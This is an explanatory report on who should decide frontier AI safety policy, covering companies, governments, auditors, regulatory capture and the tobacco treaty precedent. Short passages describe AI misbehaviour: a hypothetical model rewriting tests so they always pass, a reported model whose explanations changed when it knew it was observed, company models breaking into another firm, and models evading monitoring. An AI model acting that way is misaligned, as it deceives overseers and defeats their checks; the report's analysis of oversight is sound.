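# Who should decide AI safety policy: company leaders, governments or independent overseers

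## What is being decided, and by whom

AI safety policy is the set of decisions about how safe an AI system must be, who checks it, and what happens when it falls short. Most of it concerns a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the best known. These companies make many of the decisions themselves, governments make some, and outside testers and auditors supply evidence to both.

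People disagree about whether this is a good arrangement. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a few executives and officials settle high-stakes questions in private, with no political accountability. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data center construction to put safeguards in place. Some critics go further and would exclude institutions with poor records from these decisions. Others reply that only institutions with very large resources can keep advanced AI under control, which in practice means the big developers and the big states. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, takes a position in between, supporting independent standard-setting and auditing on top of the companies' internal safety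 systems but opposing a regulator under White House control.

Much depends on which decision one has in mind. A person can quite consistently want companies out of one and in charge of another.

### Seven decisions

- Whether to train a model. Training is the long and expensive computation that produces a model from data. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, draws its line here: according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.
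- Whether to use the model internally. Developers can put a new model to work on their own code and research before any customer sees it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of these companies, point out that a model can do harm even if the developer never releases it.
- Whether to release it, and to whom: everyone, a short list of vetted partners, or nobody.
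- Whether to halt it, by stopping a training run or withdrawing a model that people already use.
- What standard it must meet. In September 2026 leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment, as Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reported from CNN. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who took as his pattern the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the US brokerage industry regulates itself.
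- Who judges whether the model meets the standard. The judge may be the developer's own staff, an auditor it hires or a government laboratory. Most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, Brundage and colleagues found, and where a developer does open its doors, it can substantially influence the timing, the scope and the publication of the results.
- What the public learns about test results, accidents and safety plans. Governments hold things back as well as companies. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

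Different bodies can control different items on this list, and the items depend on one another. A government that can legally halt a model but sees only the test results its developer chooses to share has less power than the law suggests. The same is true of a careful judge who must apply a weak standard.

### The control problem

The control problem underlies all seven decisions. It is the problem of making sure that very capable AI systems do what their developers and society intend, and that people can correct or stop them. Suppose a company trains an AI system to write software and rewards it whenever the software passes a set of tests. The company wants working software, but training strengthens whatever behavior earns the reward, and rewriting the tests so that they always pass earns it just as well. An engineer will notice this trick within minutes in a short program, but may not notice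 it at all if the system works for days without supervision across thousands of files. A more capable system will also tend to find tricks that are harder to spot.

Brundage and colleagues list harm from a system "pursuing the wrong goal" among the risks that an audit should cover, separately from criminal misuse or theft of the model. This risk is hard to test for because a system may behave differently under test. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that OpenAI found this in GPT-6 Astra, the model it launched in September 2026, whose written explanations changed when it recognised that it was being observed. OpenAI also found that Astra has trouble hiding its reasoning on complex tasks, so the result is a warning sign but not proof of successful concealment. Still, a judge who sees only a model's answers may learn too little. The developer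 holds the better evidence (training records, monitoring logs and the model's internal workings).

### Being heard and having the last word

Decisive influence is the power to make a safety decision, while consultation means being heard before somebody else makes it. Even a tester who spends a month on a model and sends the developer an excellent memo about their concerns has only been consulted.

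In the summer of 2026, the US government went from testing an AI model to restricting access to it within a few weeks. Before Anthropic released the model, Fable 5, the government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total testing its safeguards. Anthropic then decided to release it. On 12 June the government issued an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer.

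This account is one party's version, taken from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic thought the order was a mistake and complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, but it obeyed the same day, which shows the government's decisive influence. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped the controls after about three weeks, once Anthropic had agreed to security commitments.

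The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A request formally leaves the decision with the company, but it is harder to say who is deciding when the government making the request is willing to issue orders.

A law can also grant a power but make it hard to use. In its June statement, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic later circulated. To halt a training run under that draft, the Commerce Secretary would personally have to sign off on a detailed case and take it to a single federal court in Washington. The government would have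 to prove an imminent risk and show that no milder measure would work. The judge would owe the regulator no deference, and the order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Wiblin is a critic and was reading a leaked text; a defender might call the same clauses due process.

### Who holds what in late 2026

Frontier developers usually decide whether to train, use and release their own models. They also write most of the safety standards they apply to themselves, choose many of their outside testers, and control much of what the public hears. Six technology companies promised internal controls and outside audits in the White House Accord of September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

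The US has no comprehensive federal AI statute. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to the most capable models 30 days before release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The order expressly ruled out any licensing or preclearance requirement, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). The Fable directive came ten days later and for three weeks had much the same effect as refusing a licence. So the federal government can stop a model by using powers that Congress wrote for other purposes, but it has no settled procedure for deciding when to do so.

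The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small testing body within the U.S. Commerce Department, receives $10 million a year, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that the findings will be edited for political reasons, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

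US states have filled part of the gap. Several now require developers to publish safety plans or report serious incidents, and Illinois and California have passed laws on audits. States can also sue developers, as California did in November 2026 when it sued OpenAI over what its attorney general called a "loss of control" (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

How much of this survives depends on Congress. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have stopped states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Democrats won both houses in November, and one of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would stand. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may have to proceed without her Republican co-sponsor, and they think the states may move faster than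 Congress in any case. Lawmakers and lobbyists disagree about whether that is desirable. At a panel described by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, a Republican legislator from Utah defended the states as places to test policy, while the head of a technology trade group warned of conflicting definitions and of costs that fall hardest on small firms.

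The European Union's AI Act is binding law that puts duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission's AI Office can enforce those duties. The United Kingdom relies on its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models by agreement with developers and cannot itself block a release. The institute's budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to Associated Press figures.

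Two outside evaluators come up repeatedly in the rest of this report. METR is a US non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own and how well developers monitor them. Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. OpenAI signed agreements with both in November 2026 for work inside the company.

### Conflicts of interest and the five questions

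A conflict of interest is a stake in the outcome that could bias a person's or body's judgment, even when they act in good faith. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopoly, told Tom's Hardware that many of the views on AI safety inside the industry are "very genuinely held". He also pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending huge sums while cheaper rivals, many of them Chinese, catch up. Safety rules that slowed those rivals would benefit both companies. An executive can sincerely believe in such rules and also stand to gain from them, and an outsider usually cannot tell which motivated him.

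Officials and auditors can have conflicts of interest too. The Super Intelligence Force that President Trump announced in October 2026 is supposed to both keep America in the lead and report on the risks. Several contributors to the audit proposal by Brundage and colleagues work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would presumably get some of the auditing work.

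The usual remedy is independent oversight, which means examination or control of a developer by a body that the developer does not appoint, pay or direct. Many real arrangements meet that description only in part, so it is more useful to ask who appoints the overseer, who pays it, what it may see, what it may publish and what it can stop. These questions make it possible to compare the cases ahead, which range from tobacco control to the evaluators now inside AI companies and differ in nearly every other respect.

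In a typical city, the health department appoints restaurant inspectors, and restaurants have no say in the choice. The city pays the inspectors' salaries, perhaps partly from licence fees that every restaurant owes whatever the inspectors find. An inspector may arrive unannounced, open the fridges and check the temperature of the chicken. The department publishes the findings, in some cities as a grade in the restaurant's window. If an inspector finds sewage on the kitchen floor, the department can close the restaurant that day.

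A single bad answer can undermine the inspection even if the other four are good. An owner who picks his own inspector will be tempted to pick a lenient one. If he pays her and can hire someone else next year, she has a reason to become lenient. If she sees only the dining room, her honesty does little to protect diners. If he can edit her report, diners can't tell whether the kitchen is clean or he removed the problems. And if she can only make recommendations, he can ignore them and keep serving food.

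Restaurant inspection is an imperfect comparison for AI. An inspector can check a fridge against an agreed temperature, but there is no agreed limit for how much deception by a model is too much, which is why the choice of standard matters so much. A full account of a dangerous model's weaknesses might also help an attacker, a risk that restaurant reports don't carry. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants' audits* proposes letting companies correct errors and flag real security risks in an evaluator's report, but leaving the technical conclusions to the evaluator. Like a restaurant inspector who answers to the mayor, a government tester can be independent of every company and still answer to politicians who want a particular result.

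Brundage and colleagues have proposals on most of the five questions. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties, contracts to have standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for a friendly auditor, and people who move between industry and audit jobs to observe waiting periods. They also want to find ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Auditors' access would extend to model internals, governance records and interviews with staff. They do not propose auditing as a replacement for regulation. If an auditor passes on appointment, pay, access and publication but has no power to stop anything, someone else still makes the final decision.

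## The argument for exclusion and the argument from resources

The argument for excluding institutions with poor records and the argument for relying on those with large resources each rest on several separate claims. People rarely set out either argument step by step, so its weak points are easy to miss.

### The case for keeping companies out

Jeff Hauser runs the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on government. In Chalfant's *Debatable* (2026), a collection of views on the industry's role in Congress, he argues that AI companies should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author". He would still have officials gather as much information from the companies as they can, so he objects to their deciding, not to their being heard. Joined to the complaints that other critics make about past behaviour, the argument runs:

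1. The leaders of AI companies have a conflict of interest over safety decisions.
2. Past conduct is a good guide to future conduct, and some of these institutions have poor records.
3. Other people could make the decisions at least as well.
4. So institutions with poor records should not have decisive influence over AI safety policy.

Few people deny the conflict of interest. Hauser thinks it is fundamental because American companies exist to enrich their shareholders, so nobody should believe them when they claim to act for the public. The usual reply is that a conflict of interest calls for checks but doesn't justify excluding company leaders. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation has a stake in recommending surgery, so patients get a second opinion, but they still want a surgeon to operate. Second opinions work well in surgery because the second doctor can examine the patient,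 but they work less well for AI as long as the developer controls what outside reviewers see.

The conflict of interest would also justify a broader exclusion than the one proposed, because a developer with a spotless record has the same stake in lenient policy as one with a poor record. If the conflict is enough to exclude one developer, it is enough to exclude them all, whatever their records.

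Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, has made the claim about past conduct in court. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he alleges that the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models broke into another AI company, resulted from an internal culture of putting growth and speed ahead of safety. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised tighter controls on its agents and more isolated places to test them. A promise made after a failure is weak evidence of reform, but the failure predicts future conduct only if its cause is still there. New managers might fix OpenAI's culture if that was the cause, but if the cause was competition, handing OpenAI's decisions to a rival would give them to people under the same pressure.

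Someone would also have to certify that a record is poor. Bonta is an elected politician, so a company could dismiss his judgment as political. A court's ruling would be harder to dismiss but would take longer. California filed its suit four months after the attack, and developers release new models every few months. The company also holds much of the evidence, and Bonta's office complained that OpenAI had not answered detailed questions about other incidents. If a poor record led to exclusion, every developer would have a new reason not to disclose accidents, and the company that disclosed the most could end up with the worst record.

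Every competent institution may have a conflict of interest. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, studied news coverage of AI regulation and found ten high-profile cases of people moving between public office and the industry in the United States, Britain and France. In four of them, the official held a stake in a company while in office. California also has a financial stake in the industry. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued anyway, so a financial stake doesn't always decide how an official behaves.

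A rule that excluded every institution with any fault in its record might leave nobody who understands the technology. A narrower rule would exclude an institution only from the kind of decision it has handled badly. For example, a developer that ran dangerous tests in a poorly isolated environment could lose the right to approve its own test environments but still choose how to train its models.

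### How an industry captures its regulator

Even if the companies lose their formal role and a government agency decides instead, the industry may still get what it wants through regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. In the classic account, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler claimed that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit.

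Stigler began with the state's power to force people to obey, which no company has. An industry can use that power to get cash, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products, or fix prices. The drawback of cash is that a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. Stigler's example was the quota system on imported oil, which cost Americans $5 billion or more a year in higher prices. A direct subsidy of half that sum would have been worth as much to the refiners if they had not had to share it with newcomers.

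Voters put up with this because each of them loses only a little. Carrigan and Coglianese explain in their commentary, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, that an ordinary voter has little reason to study an obscure rule. An industry with a great deal at stake has a strong reason to study it, and can offer politicians money, jobs and campaign help.

Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks threatened the railroads mainly on short journeys, so he expected stricter limits in states where the average rail journey was short, and he found them. Texas and Louisiana capped loads at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but at 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.

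The statistics are weaker evidence than that example. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that a thinly populated state would have long rail journeys and also less danger from heavy trucks, so the same pattern could appear without pressure from the railroads. They add that Stigler's sweeping claim fits badly with later events, since Congress and federal agencies soon deregulated airlines and trucking, and new environmental rules took effect over industry's objections. Sam Peltzman, an economist who developed Stigler's theory, later defended a milder version. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives his example of drug approval, which may well make medicines safer but costs so much that large firms can bear it far more easily than small ones. An expensive audit requirement for AI could likewise improve safety while favoring large firms.

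*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists features of AI that make capture more likely: rapid change, a wide gap between what companies and officials know, and the concentration of resources in a few firms. It adds that the gap reinforces itself, since officials who know they lack expertise seek it from the dominant companies, which have a stake in the outcome. Those companies can also afford to lobby. Spending on AI lobbying in Washington reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power* (2026).

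Stigler thought criticising regulators for favouring the railroads made no more sense than criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. To get different decisions, he wrote, one would have to change the regulators' political support and reward them for something other than their services to the industry. This is a problem for the argument for exclusion, because barring executives from a committee doesn't stop an official from hoping for a job at their company.

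### What experts report about AI companies

The best evidence on how capture works in AI comes from Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. A good law that companies lobbied for is therefore not capture, nor is a bad law that the industry did not influence.

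In January and February 2024 the team held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with current and former congressional staff, academics, think tank experts and others who work on AI policy. It did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) | What it looks like |
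|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies tell officials that rules would lose the race with China, or publish their own safety practices as a starting point for law |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists hold private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund university labs and supply the computing power that researchers need |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold details of how they build a model, or share only flattering examples |
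| Status | 7 | Officials defer to famous executives and to people who "build stuff" |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies sponsor content or host events with news outlets |

Most of the experts did not think the industry had captured American AI policy. A majority worried that the rules might end up weak or absent. This is the reverse of the best-known part of Stigler's theory, in which established firms want strict rules to keep out newcomers. Only three experts discussed firms using rules against competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

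The sample was small and not random, and showing people a list of channels may have prompted them to agree that the channels matter. The counts show how many experts considered a channel important, not how much it changed policy. The interviews also took place before general-purpose AI rules were in force in the United States, Britain or the EU. Even so, the two most common answers matter for the argument for exclusion, because a company that loses its seat on an official body can still set the agenda by publishing frameworks and hosting dinners.

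Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise inside government, paying academics and auditors from independent sources, and tightening the rules on moving between public and industry jobs. Most of their interviewees doubted that disclosing lobbying would be enough. A former congressional staffer told them that technical experts in congressional offices make the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. Companies fund some of those posts, so this effect could reflect company influence or better-informed lawmaking.

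Birhane and colleagues go much further, arguing that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles, but the total depends heavily on how they chose and read the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from their own collection and in 3% of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. Two people labelled each article separately. Before they discussed their differences, they agreed exactly on 21 articles and had no label in common on 35. The list also includes breaches of copyright and privacy law, which a company can commit without influencing any regulator. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show what effect the mechanisms had on regulation. Their study is more useful as a catalogue of methods than as a measure of how far capture has gone.

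### Whether outsiders can write workable rules

Supporters of the industry most strongly dispute the claim that other people could decide at least as well. Nathan Leamer, who heads a group affiliated with a pro-AI political fund, told Chalfant that it is a "dangerous fantasy" to regulate AI while keeping its builders at arm's length. He has an obvious interest in saying so. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes a similar point, though he also blames campaign finance and the revolving door for destroying trust. He thinks governments are so far behind that they often don't know which questions to ask, and that rules ignoring what developers know about their models and tests could fail or do harm.

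Suppose a legislature requires developers to prove that a model can never help a criminal break into a bank. Testers can show that a thousand attempts failed, but they can't show that every possible attempt would fail. The law would therefore ban all capable models if interpreted strictly, and otherwise would just produce paperwork. An engineer could have quickly explained this problem to the legislature.

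But the engineer could have explained it as a witness, without her employer having a vote on the law. Her employer may still choose which engineer testifies and what she brings with her, however. One staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, because the military has more of them and can always produce new ones. Outsiders can decide as well as developers only if they have people who can check what the developers tell them.

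### The case for leaving it to the powerful

The argument from resources starts with the work itself:

1. Keeping very capable AI under control takes computing power, access to unreleased models, scarce staff, secrecy and legal authority.
2. Only large companies and states have these things.
3. Whoever does the work of control should have the last word on safety.
4. So large companies and states should decide.

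Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the argument for government control in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have its own project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He wrote that "no startup can handle superintelligence," meaning AI far more capable than people. He put great weight on secrecy. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his warning that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, and cautions that he invests in AI.

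*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the same case on security grounds. It claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, but admits that a national project would also be hard to set up and secure. A sceptical reply to Aschenbrenner, *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, questions the comparison with the atomic bomb. Secrecy can protect a technology if making it depends on one step that rivals can't reproduce. To protect most military technologies, a state would have to control a whole industry, and some of what makes AI useful is easy to copy. The author's start-up needed only a few engineers and a few months to build effective software around existing models.

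The developers' version goes back to OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that within ten years AI systems could conceivably do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. The Decoder reported at the time that they called superintelligence inevitable because the benefits are large, the costs are falling and many people are working on it. They argued that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, so the leading developers should coordinate their efforts and get it right.

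The OpenAI founders, however, proposed an international agency that could inspect systems, require audits and "place restrictions on degrees of deployment", as quoted in the International Business Times article *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*. They did not ask for final authority themselves. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have also written that the future will be safer if many people share power over AI. The company's own statements therefore support its role in building AI much more strongly than they support letting it judge whether its AI is safe.

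The list of resources is reasonable, but no institution has all of them. The developers have the computing power, the unreleased models and most of the experienced staff. But they have no legal authority over one another, and if the warnings about spies are right, they can't keep secrets either. The US government can give orders and run secure facilities, but its AI testing centre is small. So the argument supports cooperation between companies and states, but it doesn't establish which should prevail when they disagree.

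Some of these resources can also be transferred. A legislature can order a developer to open its models to inspectors, and it can pay for computing time. Skilled people are harder to supply because there are few of them and developers can offer them more than a government can.

### Doing the work and judging the work

The weakest step in the argument from resources is the claim that whoever does the work should have the final say on it. Doing the work and judging it require different things. An accountant can find errors in an airline's accounts without being able to fly a plane. Brundage and colleagues, whose audit proposal the previous section described, rely on this difference when they argue against letting companies judge their own work. They point out that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to attack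 their systems.

A developer might use an AI system to write its code and a second program to watch for sabotage, and claim that the second program catches 99% of attempts. Building both takes hundreds of people and a great deal of money. A small team could check the claim by planting 200 acts of sabotage and counting how many the program misses. If the claim is true, the team should expect about two misses. If the program misses 20, the claim is false, and the team has shown this for a tiny fraction of what the system cost.

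The judges in this example still depend on the developer for the unreleased model, the watcher, time on its machines and somebody to explain the logs. A developer could deceive them by giving them a better watcher than the one it uses. Brundage and colleagues address this problem by grading audits on four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels an auditor takes much of what the company provides on trust, while at the highest the auditor could rule out any deception large enough to matter. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Judges today can therefore catch honest mistakes more reliably than deliberate deception.

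A legal right of access would stop a developer from refusing to cooperate, but the people judging it must also understand what they see, and many people with that expertise have worked for a developer or might want to. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues expected the revolving door between government and industry to become a problem, because so few credible leaders in AI policy both lack industry ties and would stay out of industry after leaving government. Auditors can also pick up the industry's assumptions by going to the same events. Overseers can still judge developers despite these problems, but they are less independent than their formal position suggests.

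Sometimes the two tasks can't be separated. If a system starts to misbehave, the engineers on duty have to decide within minutes whether to shut it down, without waiting for outside approval. An outside judge can set the shutdown rule beforehand and examine the logs afterwards.

### Options between exclusion and control

The international tobacco treaty offers a model for excluding companies entirely, while developers now have nearly full control over many AI decisions. Several arrangements fall between the two. A developer might, for example, want to release a model that sometimes got around the company's monitoring in tests.

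Hauser wants roughly an arrangement in which the developer can advise but not vote. The developer hands over its results and argues for release, and a public body decides. This removes the conflict of interest from the final decision, but the public body may still depend on the developer for its facts and even for its idea of what counts as a serious failure.

Recusal is narrower than exclusion. The developer could help write the general standard for monitoring and vote on other companies' models, but would have to step aside when its own came up, as judges do when a relative appears in court. But there are only a few frontier developers and they compete with one another, so a rival might block a good model to gain time, or pass a bad one in the hope of getting the same treatment later.

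The developer and an outside body can also share the decision, so that the model is released only if both agree. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that the government set the goals and license private regulators, which would compete to sell their services to AI companies and hold them to those goals. Officials would then supervise five or ten regulators instead of perhaps a thousand companies. *Regulatory Markets* acknowledges that a regulator that needs customers may help them cheat. Stigler would have expected this, because the regulators' income would depend on the industry.

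An outside veto leaves decisions with the developer but lets somebody else block them. The agency that OpenAI's founders described in 2023 comes close to this, although International Business Times noted that a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, might lack the authority to shut a company down. Holding a veto requires much less than running the developer, but the holder still has to know that there is something to veto. If the power covers only public release, the developer can go on using the model internally.

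These arrangements can be combined. Developers know most about how to train a model and have to act first in an emergency, so there is a good case for leaving training and emergency decisions to them. Their conflict of interest is worst when they judge their own results. Recusal or a veto loses little expertise there, provided that the outside judge has access and competent staff. Letting developers advise without a vote is easier to defend when the decision is which standard to adopt, because that choice is only partly technical.

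### Who has the right to decide

The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Others included innovation, privacy, fairness and economic security, and the goals can conflict. A strict release standard might prevent some cyberattacks but also delay a useful medical tool. Testing can estimate both effects, but it can't determine how much delay to accept for a given gain in safety.

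An elected government has a claim to make that choice because voters can remove it. Companies and expert bodies lack that claim, since a developer's chief executive answers mainly to a board and its investors, and an expert panel may answer to nobody outside its own field. A legislature can delegate some of its authority to experts by setting their task in law and keeping the power to change it. Such delegation justifies an outside veto better than technical skill alone does.

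Stigler's theory partly explains why that mandate is weak in practice. People vote for a representative every few years on dozens of issues at once, so the winner learns very little about what they want done with AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a central AI regulator would attract pressure from many groups besides the AI companies. Teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and the media all have something to lose from AI and could ask the regulator to protect them. It isn't always clear whether this would be capture or representation, because these groups are also part of the public that the regulator is supposed to serve, and some of their worries are reasonable.

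Opinion polls give some support to the case for government control. The Wall Street Journal poll found that a majority of Americans favored federal regulation, and Birhane and colleagues cite a British survey in which 72% of respondents said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI. But these answers don't show whether people would rather leave the details to ministers, an independent agency or scientists, and someone can want strict rules while distrusting the politicians who would write them.

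OpenAI's founders wanted the global public to have a say as well, according to AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI 'Superintelligence' is Like Nuclear Power*. A citizens' assembly is one way to arrange that on a smaller scale. The organisers choose people by lot to roughly reflect the population, and give them several weekends to hear evidence, question experts and agree on recommendations. Most members would own no part of an AI company and need no campaign money from one. They could reasonably consider how much risk is acceptable in return for faster medical research, though not whether a particular monitoring program works. The organisers would have to choose the experts carefully, since the experts who brief the members also influence which questions they ask. Because nobody elected the members, a parliament would still have to decide whether to act on their recommendations.

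## Tobacco control: a treaty that keeps an industry out of policy

Tobacco is the clearest precedent for excluding an industry from policymaking because of its past conduct. The Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a World Health Organization (WHO) treaty in force since 2005, requires its members to protect their tobacco policies from cigarette companies. Governments agreed to this unusual rule after the companies' internal files became public.

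### The research campaign

In 1952 *Reader's Digest*, where many Americans got their medical news, ran an article linking smoking to lung cancer. By 1954 demand for cigarettes was falling for the first time since the Great Depression. The tobacco companies took out a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate closely with the people who protect public health. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compares tobacco companies with technology companies, describes what the tobacco industry did next.

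The companies founded a research fund, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. John Hill, whose public relations firm advised them, had convinced their chief executives that supporting science was better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. By 1986 the council claimed more than $130 million in grants and nearly 2,600 published papers. Much of the work was good, but most of it was unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers usually chose the projects, and they rejected any proposal that accepted that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. They preferred research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

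A biologist could spend years studying cells with the council's money and publish only accurate results. The companies still benefited, because she wasn't studying cigarettes and they could point to her university as proof of their good intentions. Jurors in a 1990 liability trial in Mississippi saw a list of all the universities and medical schools the council had supported.

Outsiders learned how deliberate this was only after the companies' internal documents became public. Researchers published the first study of them in 1995. In 1998, a lawsuit by the state of Minnesota and a health insurer forced the major companies to release millions of pages, and a settlement with 46 states required them to post the documents online, as *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in China* recounts. The settlement also closed the Council for Tobacco Research and two other industry bodies, according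 to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*.

*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, 2025) summarises what the files contained. The companies had known for decades that their products were addictive and caused cancer. They denied both facts while designing cigarettes to be as addictive as possible. A 1989 planning document for a large British-based company shows that the industry also knew its voluntary agreements with governments did not work. It promoted them anyway, to prevent binding rules and keep its access to ministers. Under Britain's first such agreement, in 1972, cigarette packs carried "health hints" like "leave a long stub". Britain did not make health warnings compulsory until 1991.

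### What Article 5.3 allows and forbids

Article 5.3 of the treaty requires governments, in line with their own national law, to shield tobacco policy from the industry's commercial interests and from any other stake it has in the outcome. The details are in guidelines that the treaty's members adopted in 2008, reprinted in WHO's *Guidelines for implementation* (2013). The article is binding, while the guidelines only encourage governments to do the following:

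- **Contact.** Officials should deal with tobacco companies only when, and only as far as, it is strictly necessary for regulating them. Meetings should take place in public where possible, for example as hearings, and governments should publish records of them.
- **Agreements.** Governments should refuse partnerships and voluntary arrangements with the industry, including any voluntary code that it offers as a substitute for enforceable law. They should also refuse its help in drafting legislation.
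- **Appointments and money.** Nobody employed by a tobacco company should sit on a government committee or advisory group that sets health policy. Officials should take no gifts or payments from the industry and should sell any direct interest in it. Governments should ban its political donations or require full disclosure of them.
- **Information.** Companies should report regularly on production, marketing, lobbying and donations, with penalties for false reports. The guidelines leave legal protection for trade secrets in place.

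The rules are less strict with people who move between the industry and government. A former tobacco employee who applies for a post in tobacco policy only has to declare the connection, and an official who plans to join the industry soon after leaving only has to tell the institution. Besides tobacco companies, the rules also cover state-owned cigarette makers and anybody who works to further the industry's interests.

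### How Britain applies it

Britain has one of the highest levels of implementation, according to Gilmore and colleagues. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Guidance for government engagement with the tobacco industry*, updated in February 2025, applies to every government official who deals with the industry or with people affiliated with it. This broad scope matters because much of the contact happens outside the health department. The tax authority, HMRC, has its own guidance, and the UK government's *Tobacco industry* (2014) sets out what support embassies may give to tobacco companies abroad.

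Suppose an HMRC official who works on cigarette smuggling receives a conference invitation from a trade group. Under HMRC's guidance she has to consider who is organising and paying for the event, who else will attend, what her role would be and how much informal conversation it would allow. If she needs to know how to tell a counterfeit pack from a real one, she can easily justify a recorded meeting with the manufacturer, but she would find it much harder to justify going to the conference dinner.

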